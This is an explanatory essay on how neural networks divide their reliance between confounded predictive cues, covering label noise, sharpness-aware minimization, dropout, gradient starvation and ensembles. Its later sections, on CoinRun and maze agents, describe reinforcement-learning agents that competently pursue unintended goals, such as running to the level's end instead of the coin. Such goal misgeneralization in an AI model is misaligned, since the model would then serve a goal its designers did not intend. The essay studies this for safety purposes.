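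One example of this is a training set whose inputs contain only the two confounded cues. It has just two distinct inputs, one for each label. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the model can't tell the mislabelled examples from the rest, and the best total contribution is 0.8. The errors never go away, and when the model trains on one randomly chosen example at a time, they act as label noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. In two-layer pathways, they would cause the same drift towards the smaller cue. If each step used the whole dataset, the errors would average out the same way every time and there would be no drift.

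Photographs are different because a large network can memorise each one's label from its incidental details. If the wrong labels were fixed, the network would learn them as well as colour and shape, and any drift would end once it had memorised the wrong labels.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

If label noise favours flat solutions only slowly, one could search for them directly with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM moves the weights a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Damian and colleagues note that at a perfect fit SAM penalises the largest curvature of the loss, whereas label noise at small learning rates penalises the sum of all the curvatures. In the two-cue example the loss is curved in only one direction at a perfect fit, so the two penalties favour the same solutions. Based on flatness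 alone, SAM would therefore favour the smaller cue in two-layer pathways and neither cue in fully connected layers.

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, offer an explanation that doesn't rely on flatness. They built a task with two fully predictive cues, an easy one whose classes a straight line separates and a hard one whose classes form two interleaved spirals. The network processed each cue separately and combined the two results with a pair of final weights. To simplify the analysis, they let SAM's uphill move change only those final weights.

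The uphill move lowers a cue's final weight in proportion to how well the network already detects that cue. Suppose that, for one example, the easy cue gives a signal of 2 and the hard cue 0.5, both final weights are 1, and the move has length 0.5. The final weights become about 0.51 and 0.88, and the output falls from 2.5 to about 1.5. Two things follow for the gradient at the new point:

- The example counts for more. Under the logistic loss its weight in the update rises from 0.076 to 0.187, because the easy cue no longer makes the prediction look so certain.
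- The hard cue gets a larger share of the update, since the gradient reaches each cue's layers through its final weight.

Together, these two effects make the step for the hard cue about 2.2 times as large as in ordinary training, and the step for the easy cue about 1.3 times as large. These numbers are illustrative, but Springer and colleagues measured both effects in their network. Adding either effect alone to ordinary training improved detection of the spiral, and adding both matched SAM.

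They then compared SAM with ordinary training on four image datasets, using probes. A probe is a simple linear classifier trained on a network's internal features to test whether they predict a given cue. They trained the probes on balanced data in which the two cues were independent. The table gives the percentage of errors, averaged over four runs.

| Dataset | Easy cue, ordinary training | Easy cue, SAM | Hard cue, ordinary training | Hard cue, SAM |
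|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (hair colour and gender) | 10.9 | 8.7 | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Birds on land or water backgrounds | 11.7 | 7.8 | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| Digits paired with cars or aeroplanes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Digits paired with clothing | 5.8 | 0.3 | 11.6 | 10.5 |

The hard cue became easier to read in every case. The improvement is clearest for the faces, but for the birds and the clothing it is no larger than the variation between runs. The third dataset comes closest to confounded cues because the digit and the vehicle agreed on every training example.

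A probe measures whether the features contain a cue, but the network's output may ignore that cue. Springer and colleagues say that they did not measure how much the classifier relied on each cue. In the spiral task, the ratio between the two real final weights hardly changed with the strength of SAM. Only the temporary weights after the uphill move were more balanced. The output might still use the two cues more evenly, since a better-detected spiral contributes more at the same final weight, but confirming this would require a test with a cue neutralised.

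The features are useful even if the output doesn't depend on them. Someone who later obtains data in which the cues disagree can retrain only the last layer, and Springer and colleagues report that SAM improved results when they did this on the birds, the faces and other datasets. Additive weight noise, like SAM, computes the gradient at disturbed weights, but its disturbance is random, so on average it doesn't lower the final weight of the better-learned cue. The rebalancing that Springer and colleagues describe depends on choosing the direction that raises the loss most, so their results don't apply to weight noise or label noise.

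## What trained networks have done with two predictive cues

By the calculations so far, dropout on hidden units should do little to make a network use a second cue, and dropout on inputs should have a strong effect only if it deletes a whole cue at once. Few experiments seem to vary dropout and then check which cue a network uses. In the most direct one, Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which one easy cue and many harder cues each gave the right answer on every example.

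### One easy cue and 49 harder ones

Each example in the LMS-7 dataset starts as 50 numbers. The first, the easy cue, lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Each of the other 49 is a harder cue called a 7-slab. Its values fall into seven narrow bands between −1 and 1, and neighbouring bands belong to opposite classes, so a classifier needs six thresholds to use it.

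Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, using dropout rates of 0, 0.05 and 0.10 and two strengths of weight decay. They then randomised either the easy cue or all 49 harder cues and measured the AUC, which is 1 if the network's scores rank the two classes perfectly and 0.5 if the ranking is no better than chance. Randomising the easy cue lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.50, while randomising all the harder cues left it at 1.00. Depth, weight decay and dropout rate made no difference to these results.

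An AUC of 0.50 is stronger evidence of commitment than an accuracy of 50%. In the two-cue example, a model with contributions of 0.8 and 0.2 has an accuracy of 50% when colour is random, but it still ranks 75% of pairs from opposite classes correctly, which is an AUC of 0.75. The networks trained on LMS-7 ranked such pairs no better than chance.

When Shah and colleagues removed the easy cue from the data, networks learned the harder cues and reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples. With the easy cue present, networks still relied on it after changes to the optimizer, the activation function, and the size of the starting weights, which were made ten times larger or smaller than usual. On images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, four large image networks ignored the vehicle, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicle alone.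 Shah and colleagues extend their claim about dropout to the image data, but their table of dropout results covers only LMS-7.

### How much this test can show

The drop rates were low, and the paper doesn't specify whether dropout was applied to the inputs, the hidden units or both. Neither limitation undermines the result for hidden units, because even high rates of hidden-unit dropout created no preference for using both cues in the linear calculation.

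If dropout also acted on the inputs, the way the data were prepared would have weakened its effect. Shah and colleagues apply a random rotation to their synthetic examples before training, so each of the 50 inputs contains a little of every cue. Dropping a single input therefore adds noise to every cue instead of removing the easy one. At a drop rate of 0.10, dropout adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.15 to the value of each cue that the network could recover from the inputs.

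That blur hurts the harder cues most. The centres of neighbouring bands in a 7-slab are about 0.31 apart, so noise of this size moves a value closer to a band of the wrong class about 30% of the time. It changes the sign of the easy cue only about 2% of the time. A network could compensate by averaging many of the harder cues, but between the easy cue and any one harder cue, input dropout on rotated data favours the easy one. These figures are calculated from the description of the dataset and are not published results.

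The test therefore provides little evidence about the case where theory most clearly predicts hedging, in which each cue occupies one input and dropout deletes the whole cue. Repeating the experiment without the rotation, and with dropout only on the inputs, would test that prediction directly. With one easy cue and 49 harder ones, each in its own input, the penalty would favour spreading the output's dependence over all 50 cues.

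### Gradient starvation

The logistic loss also helps explain why dropout changed so little. It weights each example's update by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the network's output, signed so that positive values favor the right label. The weight is 0.5 when the output is zero and falls towards zero as the network becomes confident in the right label. If the easy cue makes the network confident first, little gradient remains for learning the harder cue.

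*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for a version of this effect, in which features that appear in most examples of a class slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition for cues that differ in strength, in which one cue starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. It proves that the stronger of two overlapping features starves the weaker one in a very wide network whose weights barely move during training with the logistic loss and weight decay.

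The linear two-cue example fits the same definition under the squared loss. Without noise, shape contributes 0.5 if the cues are equally large and 0.2 if colour is twice as large. *Gradient Starvation* conjectures that models trained with the squared loss can be more robust because they lack starvation. This seems doubtful for confounded cues, because the gradient of the squared loss also falls to zero once colour has fitted the data.

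Starvation alone doesn't determine the split. In a linear model, the shrinking weight scales the colour and shape updates equally, so their ratio stays at a1² to a2². Starvation matters more when the harder cue takes time to become useful. A 7-slab value is as likely to be positive as negative in both classes, so on its own it has no correlation with the label that a weight could learn from at the start of training. The easy cue is correlated with the label from the start, so by the time hidden units could have combined to detect the bands, the network has already used the easy cue to remove most of the error.

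Shah and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a simpler dataset with one linear cue, one 3-slab cue and many uninformative inputs. Their network had one hidden layer and fixed output weights, and was trained with the hinge loss. After a small number of steps, the network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, and its weights on the slab cue have hardly moved. Its weights on the linear cue are larger than those on the slab cue by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. Further training changes almost nothing, because the hinge loss gives no gradient on an example once it is classified correctly by a large enough margin.

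### How much signal each kind of dropout restores

Dropout can counter starvation only by making the network less confident on some steps. Suppose colour already contributes 5 and shape contributes nothing yet. The table gives an example's average weight in the update under the logistic loss, calculated directly.

| Noise | Drop rate 0.1 | Drop rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Hidden-unit dropout, 100 units all reading colour | 0.0068 | 0.0076 |
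| Input dropout, colour in a single input | 0.053 | 0.25 |

Hidden-unit dropout barely strengthens the signal, because the 90 or so remaining units still carry colour. Input dropout raises it about eightfold at a drop rate of 0.1, because the weight returns to 0.5 whenever colour is missing. If colour is spread equally across 100 inputs, input dropout does no better than hidden-unit dropout. Cue dropout would restore the signal however many inputs carry colour, which fits Tamkin and colleagues' result from deleting whole overlaid digits.

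*Gradient Starvation* includes a second test of dropout, on points that form two interleaved crescents. The network had two layers and 500 hidden units. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. A small shift opened a narrow horizontal gap between the crescents, so horizontal position alone could separate the classes, and the boundary became a nearly straight vertical line. Dropout, weight decay, batch normalization (which rescales activations within each batch), a different optimizer and longer training all failed to restore the curved boundary.

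The paper shows the outcome as pictures of the boundary, averaged over ten runs. The vertical axis is informative but doesn't separate the crescents by itself, so the task is not quite a choice between two sufficient cues. The outcome agrees with the result on LMS-7, but it adds only modest evidence because the text gives no drop rate and the layers are unclear.

### Starting from the harder cue

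If networks rely on the easy cue because they learn it first, a network that already uses the harder cue should be less likely to switch. Shah and colleagues tested this by training a network on 7-slab cues alone until it was 100% accurate. They then mixed its weights with random ones in varying proportions, replaced one slab that the network was not using with the easy linear cue, and resumed training.

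When at most half of each starting weight came from the slab network, the trained network still relied only on the linear cue. With a larger share, it still relied on the slabs somewhat, but much less than at the start. Even a network that began with the slab network's weights unchanged came to use the linear cue as well. Shah and colleagues suggest that its loss was not quite zero at the start, so using the linear cue could still reduce it.

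The linear two-cue example behaves similarly under the logistic loss. Suppose shape initially contributes 4 to the output and colour contributes nothing, but the colour input is twice as large as the shape input. The loss is then 0.018, and gradient descent raises colour's contribution four times as fast as shape's. If training stops when the loss reaches 0.01, colour contributes about 0.5 and shape about 4.1. If training continues until their total is 9, colour contributes 4 and shape 5. Shape's head start therefore produces hedging for a while, and how much hedging remains depends on how long training lasts. Under the squared loss, a network in which shape already contributes the full target of 1 would start with no error and never adopt colour.

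### Cues of unequal difficulty

LMS-7 pairs an extremely easy cue with very hard ones. Scimeca and colleagues studied cues that people might consider equally natural, such as the colour, size, shape and orientation of drawn objects. They trained three kinds of network on images in which these cues always agreed: a simple feed-forward network, a 20-layer convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They ran each experiment ten times from different random starting weights.

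To measure how much each network relied on each cue, the researchers tested it on every combination of cue values and scored its answers separately against the labels that each cue would give. With three classes, a network that follows colour alone scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue. With only two cues, a network that followed each one half the time when they conflicted would score about 67% for both.

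All three kinds of network scored near 100% on colour. The feed-forward network and the vision transformer scored at chance on the other cues, but the convolutional network also picked up size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the set of confounded cues, the networks favoured size instead.

On photographs of faces, no cue dominated as strongly, but all three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. These cues did not fully account for the networks' accuracy on images where all three agreed, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. In both datasets, the order of preference varied little between starting weights or types of network, so it seems to come mainly from the cues.

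They also found that the loss was flatter around solutions based on the preferred cue than around solutions based on less preferred cues. They obtained the latter solutions by training on the full set of combinations with labels that followed the chosen cue. If flatness means the same thing here as in the theory of label noise, the slow drift towards flat solutions under label noise would reinforce the network's first choice. In the calculation for separate two-layer pathways, the drift instead favoured the smaller cue. Plots of the loss along random directions can't show which result applies to a full-sized network, and the researchers did not train with label noise.

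### Cues of equal difficulty

When cues are equally easy to learn, a network's random starting weights can determine which one it uses. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with many 5-slab cues, all equally predictive and equally complex, and networks with different starting weights relied on different cues. Making cues equally easy therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will use more than one of them.

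Small differences in starting weights can strongly affect how much a network uses each cue. Suppose colour and shape are equally large, each has its own pathway, and colour's weights all start at 0.12 and shape's at 0.10. With two layers per pathway, training without noise ends with colour contributing 0.59 and shape 0.41. With three layers, the contributions are 0.95 and 0.05, because each weight's growth now depends on the product of the other two in its pathway, so a small early lead becomes much larger.

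Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, built a theory of image classification on this kind of choice between cues. They call data "multi-view" if each class has several cues and most examples show all of them. Most pictures of cars, for example, show both headlights and wheels, either of which is enough to recognise a car, but some show only one.

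In Allen-Zhu and Li's simplest example, 80% of the images show both of a class's cues, 10% show only the first and 10% only the second. A network quickly learns one of the two cues, each with probability one half, depending on its starting weights. It then classifies 90% of the training images correctly, and those images contribute almost nothing more to the gradient. The network memorises the remaining 10% from incidental noise, so it ends with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks and a large number of classes.

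An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several independently trained networks, uses both cues even though each network relies on only one, because some of the networks will have learned each cue. On a standard dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, one type of network had an average accuracy of 76.4%, and an ensemble of ten reached 81.1%. Allen-Zhu and Li found further evidence that images contain several usable cues by training networks on only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of an existing network. For one network size, single-network accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.9%, while ensemble accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.2%.

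An ensemble gains from the independence of its members. When Allen-Zhu and Li also trained the sum of ten networks as a single model, its accuracy was 73.2%, below that of one network trained alone. Dropout trains many thinned networks, but they are not independent either, since they share the small initial differences that decide which cue gets ahead, so dropout may not collect cues as an ensemble does. Shah and colleagues tested dropout only on the data with an easy cue, so their experiments do not show whether it would make a network spread its reliance when no cue has an advantage, which is where a weak incentive to share would be most likely to have an effect.

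Ensembling also doesn't improve accuracy when every network relies on the same easier cue. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on two datasets. In the first, the cues were equally simple slabs, and averaging five networks raised test accuracy from a single network's 75% to about 90%. The second had a noisy linear cue and many perfectly reliable 7-slab cues. Every network relied on the linear cue and made the same mistakes, so accuracy stayed at 75% for ensembles of three, five and ten.

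### Learning a second cue from another network's outputs

A single network can learn both cues from an ensemble that uses them if it is trained to match the ensemble's outputs, a method called knowledge distillation. In the multi-view theory, an image of one class may contain a faint trace of another class's cue, such as a headlight that looks a little like a cat's eye. An ensemble that has learned all the cues gives the other class a small score, and a network that hasn't learned that cue can't reproduce the score. The mismatch provides an error signal that the ordinary label does not. In the experiment with 100 classes, distillation raised the single network's accuracy from 76.4% to 79.0%.

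Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, question this explanation. In self-distillation, a network learns from the outputs of an earlier network of the same design. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the second network keeps the first one's cues and adds those it would have found on its own. If so, repeating the procedure should keep adding cues and raising accuracy. Pham and colleagues ran three rounds on a standard dataset with ten classes. In one setting, accuracy rose from 95.57% to 95.80% after the first round, then was 95.58% after the second and 95.62% after the third.

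The gain after the first round vanished, which counts against the multi-view account. Some of the other runs, which used stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), improved in every round. Most of the changes were around 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The experiment also tests why self-distillation helps. It doesn't settle whether networks with different starting weights use different cues, which the 5-slab results show more directly.

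### Making the easy cue less reliable

In all the cases above, the easy cue was right on every or nearly every training example. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) lowered its reliability in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*. They drew small black-and-white images with two cues, either of which identified the class. One was the distribution of scattered pixels, which could be uniform or concentrated in the centre or the corner. The other was a code of three symbols, each a plus sign or a cross, placed at random positions. Learning the symbols alone took an average of 849 passes through the data, and learning the pixel distribution alone took 95.

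They trained networks on four versions of the images: both cues always right, the pattern wrong in 23% of the images, symbols only, and the pattern only. They then tested each network on all four. The table gives the percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs, of networks with one hidden layer of 100 units.

| Training images | Both cues | Symbols only | Pattern only | Pattern wrong in 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
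| Both cues always right | 97.5 | 33.3 | 96.2 | 75.6 |
| Pattern wrong in 23% | 96.3 | 85.0 | 77.4 | 87.1 |
| Symbols only | 67.9 | 100 | 38.7 | 68.0 |
| Pattern only | 79.2 | 33.5 | 99.3 | 64.3 |

When both cues were always right, the network scored at chance on the symbols alone, but it may have ignored them less than that score suggests. Removing the pattern leaves symbols scattered evenly over the image, which resembles the uniform pattern of the first class, so the network may have chosen that class every time. The last column is firmer evidence that the network followed the pattern when the cues conflicted, since 75.6% is close to the 77% of images in which the pattern was right.

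When the pattern was wrong in 23% of the training images, the network used both cues, even though the symbols were always right. It was 85.0% accurate on symbols alone and 77.4% on the pattern alone, and when the two sometimes disagreed, its accuracy was higher than the pattern's reliability. The network was trained without dropout, so the result shows that the data can strongly shift which cues a network relies on even when the training procedure stays the same.

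Making one cue slightly less reliable may not be enough to make a network use another. Shah and colleagues made their linear cue right on 95% of examples and each 7-slab cue right on all of them. They searched 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for six network sizes. The best networks were still only 94% to 95% accurate on new examples, and randomising the linear cue reduced their accuracy to chance.

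Most of these networks nevertheless fitted more than 99% of the training examples, so they had memorised nearly all the exceptions. The 10% of images that a network memorises in the multi-view theory have the same role. Exceptions push a network towards the second cue only if learning that cue is easier than memorising them. The number of exceptions, the difficulty of the cue and the size of the network all matter, and these experiments changed all three together.

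### Penalising confidence

*Gradient Starvation* proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output. In ordinary training, a network can reduce its loss on a hard example by giving more weight to a cue it already uses, but this also raises its output on examples it already classifies confidently. Because the penalty grows with those outputs, learning a new cue becomes the better way to reduce the total loss.

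Under the squared loss, hidden-unit dropout in a linear network adds a penalty of the same form, (q/(pk))·f², where k is the number of units. Under the logistic loss, the dropout penalty shrinks as the network becomes confident, so the output can keep growing. Spectral decoupling stops this growth. With a penalty of 0.005·f², the strength the paper used on one set of small photographs, the output settles at about 3.4 in the two-cue example. Spectral decoupling does not change the split between exactly confounded linear cues, because the penalty depends only on their total. It can change the split only if the strength of the cues varies from one example to another.

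The paper tested spectral decoupling on handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 25% of the labels flipped so that shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label on 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%.

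The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour, but it was less confident when colour was the only cue. On blank coloured images, where only the misleading colour remained, it and the ordinary network both scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour. The ordinary network was almost certain of its answers, while the network with spectral decoupling was much less confident. When a digit was also present, the digit's shape could outweigh the colour in the network with spectral decoupling.

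These results depend on information that a practitioner may lack. The designers tuned the settings of every method in the comparison on the test images, which the paper warns isn't possible in general. In a second experiment, networks classified hair colour in photographs of faces, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. That version of the method had four separately tuned settings.

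### When the easy cue becomes reliable

How reliable a cue is early in training also matters. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* varied how reliably texture predicted the label during this phase. Networks often failed on conflict images if texture had been highly predictive, and did better if it had been visible but less predictive.

Degrading the images was not enough to make networks use both cues when texture still predicted the label. Input dropout on photographs has the same limitation, since it degrades every image but leaves colour or texture as predictive of the label as before.

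Training first on data with less predictive texture also helped only temporarily. On small photographs with added textures, it reduced or delayed reliance on texture, but later training on data in which texture was highly predictive could quickly undo this. Similarly, the networks that Shah and colleagues started from the harder cue began to use the linear cue once the training data made it sufficient.

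## What hedging and committing each mean when the cues come apart

A network that hedges and one that commits give the same answers as long as the cues agree. How they differ once the cues separate depends on whether one cue disappears or starts pointing to the wrong answer.

### A worked example

With the logistic loss, the output f in the two-cue example is a logit, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f)). If the contributions of colour and shape add up to 10, the network gives the right label a probability of 99.995% while the cues agree, however it divides the total between them.

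The hedger in the table gets 5.5 from colour and 4.5 from shape. The other two networks get all 10 from one cue.

| Network | Shape neutralised | Colour neutralised | Cues in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedger (5.5 colour, 4.5 shape) | 99.6% | 98.9% | 73% for colour's answer |
| Committed to colour | 99.995% | 50% | 99.995% for colour's answer |
| Committed to shape | 50% | 99.995% | 99.995% for shape's answer |

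Losing one cue hardly affects a hedging network, because the remaining logit of 4.5 is still close to certainty. When the cues conflict, their contributions subtract, leaving a logit of only 1. A committed network is at chance when its cue is missing. When the cues conflict, it is nearly certain, but it is right only if it committed to the cue the designer intended.

Suppose the cues are equally easy to learn, so the random seed, which sets the starting weights, decides which one the network favours. Colour is the intended cue. Half the committed networks follow it, and half the hedging networks lean towards it. The next table averages over seeds.

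| Networks | Accuracy, one cue neutralised | Loss, one cue neutralised | Accuracy, conflict | Loss, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgers | 100% | 0.008 | 50% | 0.81 |
| Committed | 75% | 0.35 | 50% | 5.0 |

When the cues conflict, hedging makes the wrong answers less confident but no less frequent. If one cue is easier and every seed favours it, hedging and committing networks both have 100% accuracy in conflicts when the easier cue is the intended one, and 0% when it isn't.

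The hedger's modest confidence also depends on the total staying at 10. With the same 55 to 45 split between the cues, a total of 20 gives 88% confidence in a conflict, and a total of 100 gives 99.995%. The logistic loss keeps pushing the total up, so a network that keeps the same split eventually becomes as certain in a conflict as a committed one.

Input dropout prevents this in the linear example because it holds the gap between the two contributions roughly constant while both grow. If the colour cue is twice as large as the shape cue and p = 1/2, confidence in colour's answer settles near 67%. Without noise, when the contributions total 10, colour contributes 8 and the confidence is already 99.8%.

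### The coin and the end of the level

Reinforcement learning trains a network, called an agent, to choose actions that earn reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied agents whose training environment contained confounded cues to the reward. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues an unintended goal.

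One of their environments was CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward. In the test levels the coin was placed randomly. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently.

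The agents' commitment was not quite total. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that cannot see the coin would run into it by accident. Their agents missed the coin less often than this estimate predicts, which suggests that the coin had a small effect on their behaviour.

Different parts of the same agent also relied on different cues. The agent had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor walked straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic seems to have learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

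Dropout has been tried in CoinRun, but not as a test of hedging. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, who introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), found that dropout improved performance on levels the agent had not seen. Those levels came from the same generator, which always puts the coin at the end, so running right still earned the reward. The experiment therefore did not test which cue the agent would follow if the two conflicted. Langosco and colleagues list no dropout among their training settings.

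### Colour against shape in a maze

In CoinRun, one of the competing goals was a direction. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze, so colour and shape were confounded. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way.

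A conflict test like this measures only the difference between two contributions. If an agent made one random choice per maze, a preference of 89% would correspond to a difference of about 2.1 in log-odds. Contributions of 2.1 and 0 would produce that difference, and so would 6.1 and 4. An agent with the first pair would ignore a red line on its own in the maze, while an agent with the second would almost always go to it.

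In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment in a smaller maze that made training about 60 times faster. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated an 80% preference as a complete preference.

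Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several had no preference but still reached one object or the other quickly. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

Images encode yellow as full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can detect a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. An agent that relies on the green channel will also pursue a green line, so it may look as though it has learned the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that this behaviour comes mostly from an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

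The red and green channels are therefore confounded cues that carry the same signal at the same strength. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on a plain black background and made them choose between a red line and a green line, about as many agents preferred red as green. Many others had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. So when the cues were about equally easy, the same training procedure produced some agents that committed to one color and others that hedged.

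The agents' preferences between the red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so channels don't fully explain their preferences. One agent liked the green line best, then the red line, then the yellow gem, which may mean it had also learned something about shape.

A small sample can miss rare outcomes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating competently.

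### A maze network with two goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. For the first, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. For the others, it was at a random place within a top-right square, whose side ranged from 2 to 15 cells depending on the network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the network trained with a 5-by-5 square.

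They sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the roughly 5,000 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy: the cheese's distance from the corner, its straight-line distance from the fork, and the number of steps between it and the fork. Greater distances made the network less likely to go for the cheese.

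The network was hedging, because both the cheese and the corner affected its behaviour, although it was trained without dropout. Using both cues was useful in training. Going to the corner brought the network close to the cheese but often didn't earn the reward, since the cheese could be in any free cell of the 5-by-5 square. The networks trained with squares of side 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region. Training with a slightly unreliable cue seems to have produced hedging here, as it did when Wolnitza and Dellen made one of their cues unreliable.

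Experiments that changed the network's internal activations support this reading. Of the 128 channels in one layer, 11 tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of those channels with ones from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

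They could also weaken the pursuit of cheese by subtracting one pattern of activations, strengthen the pursuit of the corner by adding another, or do both at once. But adding the cheese pattern did not make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner pattern did not make it avoid the corner. Unlike the contributions c1 and c2, the two goals could not be raised or lowered freely.

The network seemed to switch between goals depending on where it was, rather than having a steady 71% preference for cheese. The team's blog post of the same name, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes a maze in which the network came within three tiles of the cheese and then turned away to the corner. In some mazes it reached neither the cheese nor the corner. The team at first dismissed such cases as exceptions, but later decided that the network's goals were richer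 than a combination of "get cheese" and "go to the corner".

The network also looked competent under training conditions. In an online discussion, monte m reported that it always found the cheese when the cheese was in the 5-by-5 square used in training. Outside the square, its chance of success depended clearly, though not linearly, on the cheese's position relative to the corner.

### Whether noise makes a wrong goal less likely

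One might hope that training with noise would protect an agent from learning the wrong goal, by making it give some weight to every goal that fits the training data. The argument needs four premises:

1. The noise sometimes removes a whole cue, so relying on one cue is costly.
2. The network learns both cues before training ends.
3. The intended cue gets enough weight to prevail when the cues conflict.
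4. A compromise between the cues is safer than a random choice of one.

Most kinds of noise don't remove cues as required. Hidden-unit dropout and noise on the weights or labels leave every cue in the input. Agents add a further difficulty, because a goal such as moving right isn't located in any part of the image.

If dropout could delete the coin but not the direction, the penalty in the two-cue example would fall only on the coin's contribution, c1. With c2 as the direction's contribution, the average squared loss would be (1 − c1 − c2)² + (q/p)·c1², which is zero at c1 = 0 and c2 = 1. Noise on only one cue therefore makes the network commit to the other, which here would be the direction, the wrong goal.

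The premise is more plausible when each cue has its own channel. In the mazes with yellow lines, a trainer could blank the red channel in some levels and the green channel in others, and in theory the agents would learn to use both channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not try this. Blanking channels this way requires knowing the candidate cues in advance, and a trainer who knows them can often separate them in the data instead.

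Even with the right kind of noise, simplicity bias may keep the network from learning the harder cue in time. Removing the easy cue on some steps restores the learning signal, but the network must then learn the harder cue mostly from those steps, which are a tenth of the data at a drop rate of 0.1.

The CoinRun results are somewhat encouraging. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of training levels, agents pursued it far more often in the tests. The agents could evidently recognise the coin and needed only a small amount of data that rewarded doing so. But this experiment changed the levels, so it doesn't show that noise would have had the same effect.

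The weakest premise is that the intended cue will prevail. Noise carries no information about which cue the designer intended. Under input dropout, how the weight is split depends on how many inputs carry each cue, and with the logistic loss, the larger cue keeps the larger share. The intended cue is often harder to detect, so there is little reason to expect it to get more than half the weight.

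With more cues, hedging protects well against separate failures but badly against failures that happen together. Suppose ten cues each contribute 1 to a total of 10, and only one of them is intended. If one unintended cue reverses, the output is still 8, so the network is right with 99.97% confidence. If all nine unintended cues reverse together, the output is −8 and the network is wrong with the same confidence. A network that had committed to one cue at random would have had a one in ten chance of following the intended one. A move from training to deployment could easily change many cues at once.

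A defender of the argument could say that the intended cue doesn't have to win, because a hesitant network is safer than a confident one that may be wrong. This advantage lasts only while the gap between the two cues' contributions stays small. In the example with a total of 10, a system that referred every decision below 95% confidence to a person would refer all of the hedging network's decisions on conflicting cues and none of the committed network's.

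Committing also has the advantage of being easier to detect. A committed network falls to chance when its cue is neutralised, while a hedging network gives nearly the right output with either cue missing, so only a conflict test shows that it would follow the wrong cue. Comparing seeds can also expose the ambiguity. If each network commits to one of two cues at random, the chance that five of them all use the same one is about 6%, so they would usually disagree. This fails if simplicity bias leads every network to the same cue, as it mostly did with the yellow gem and the red line.

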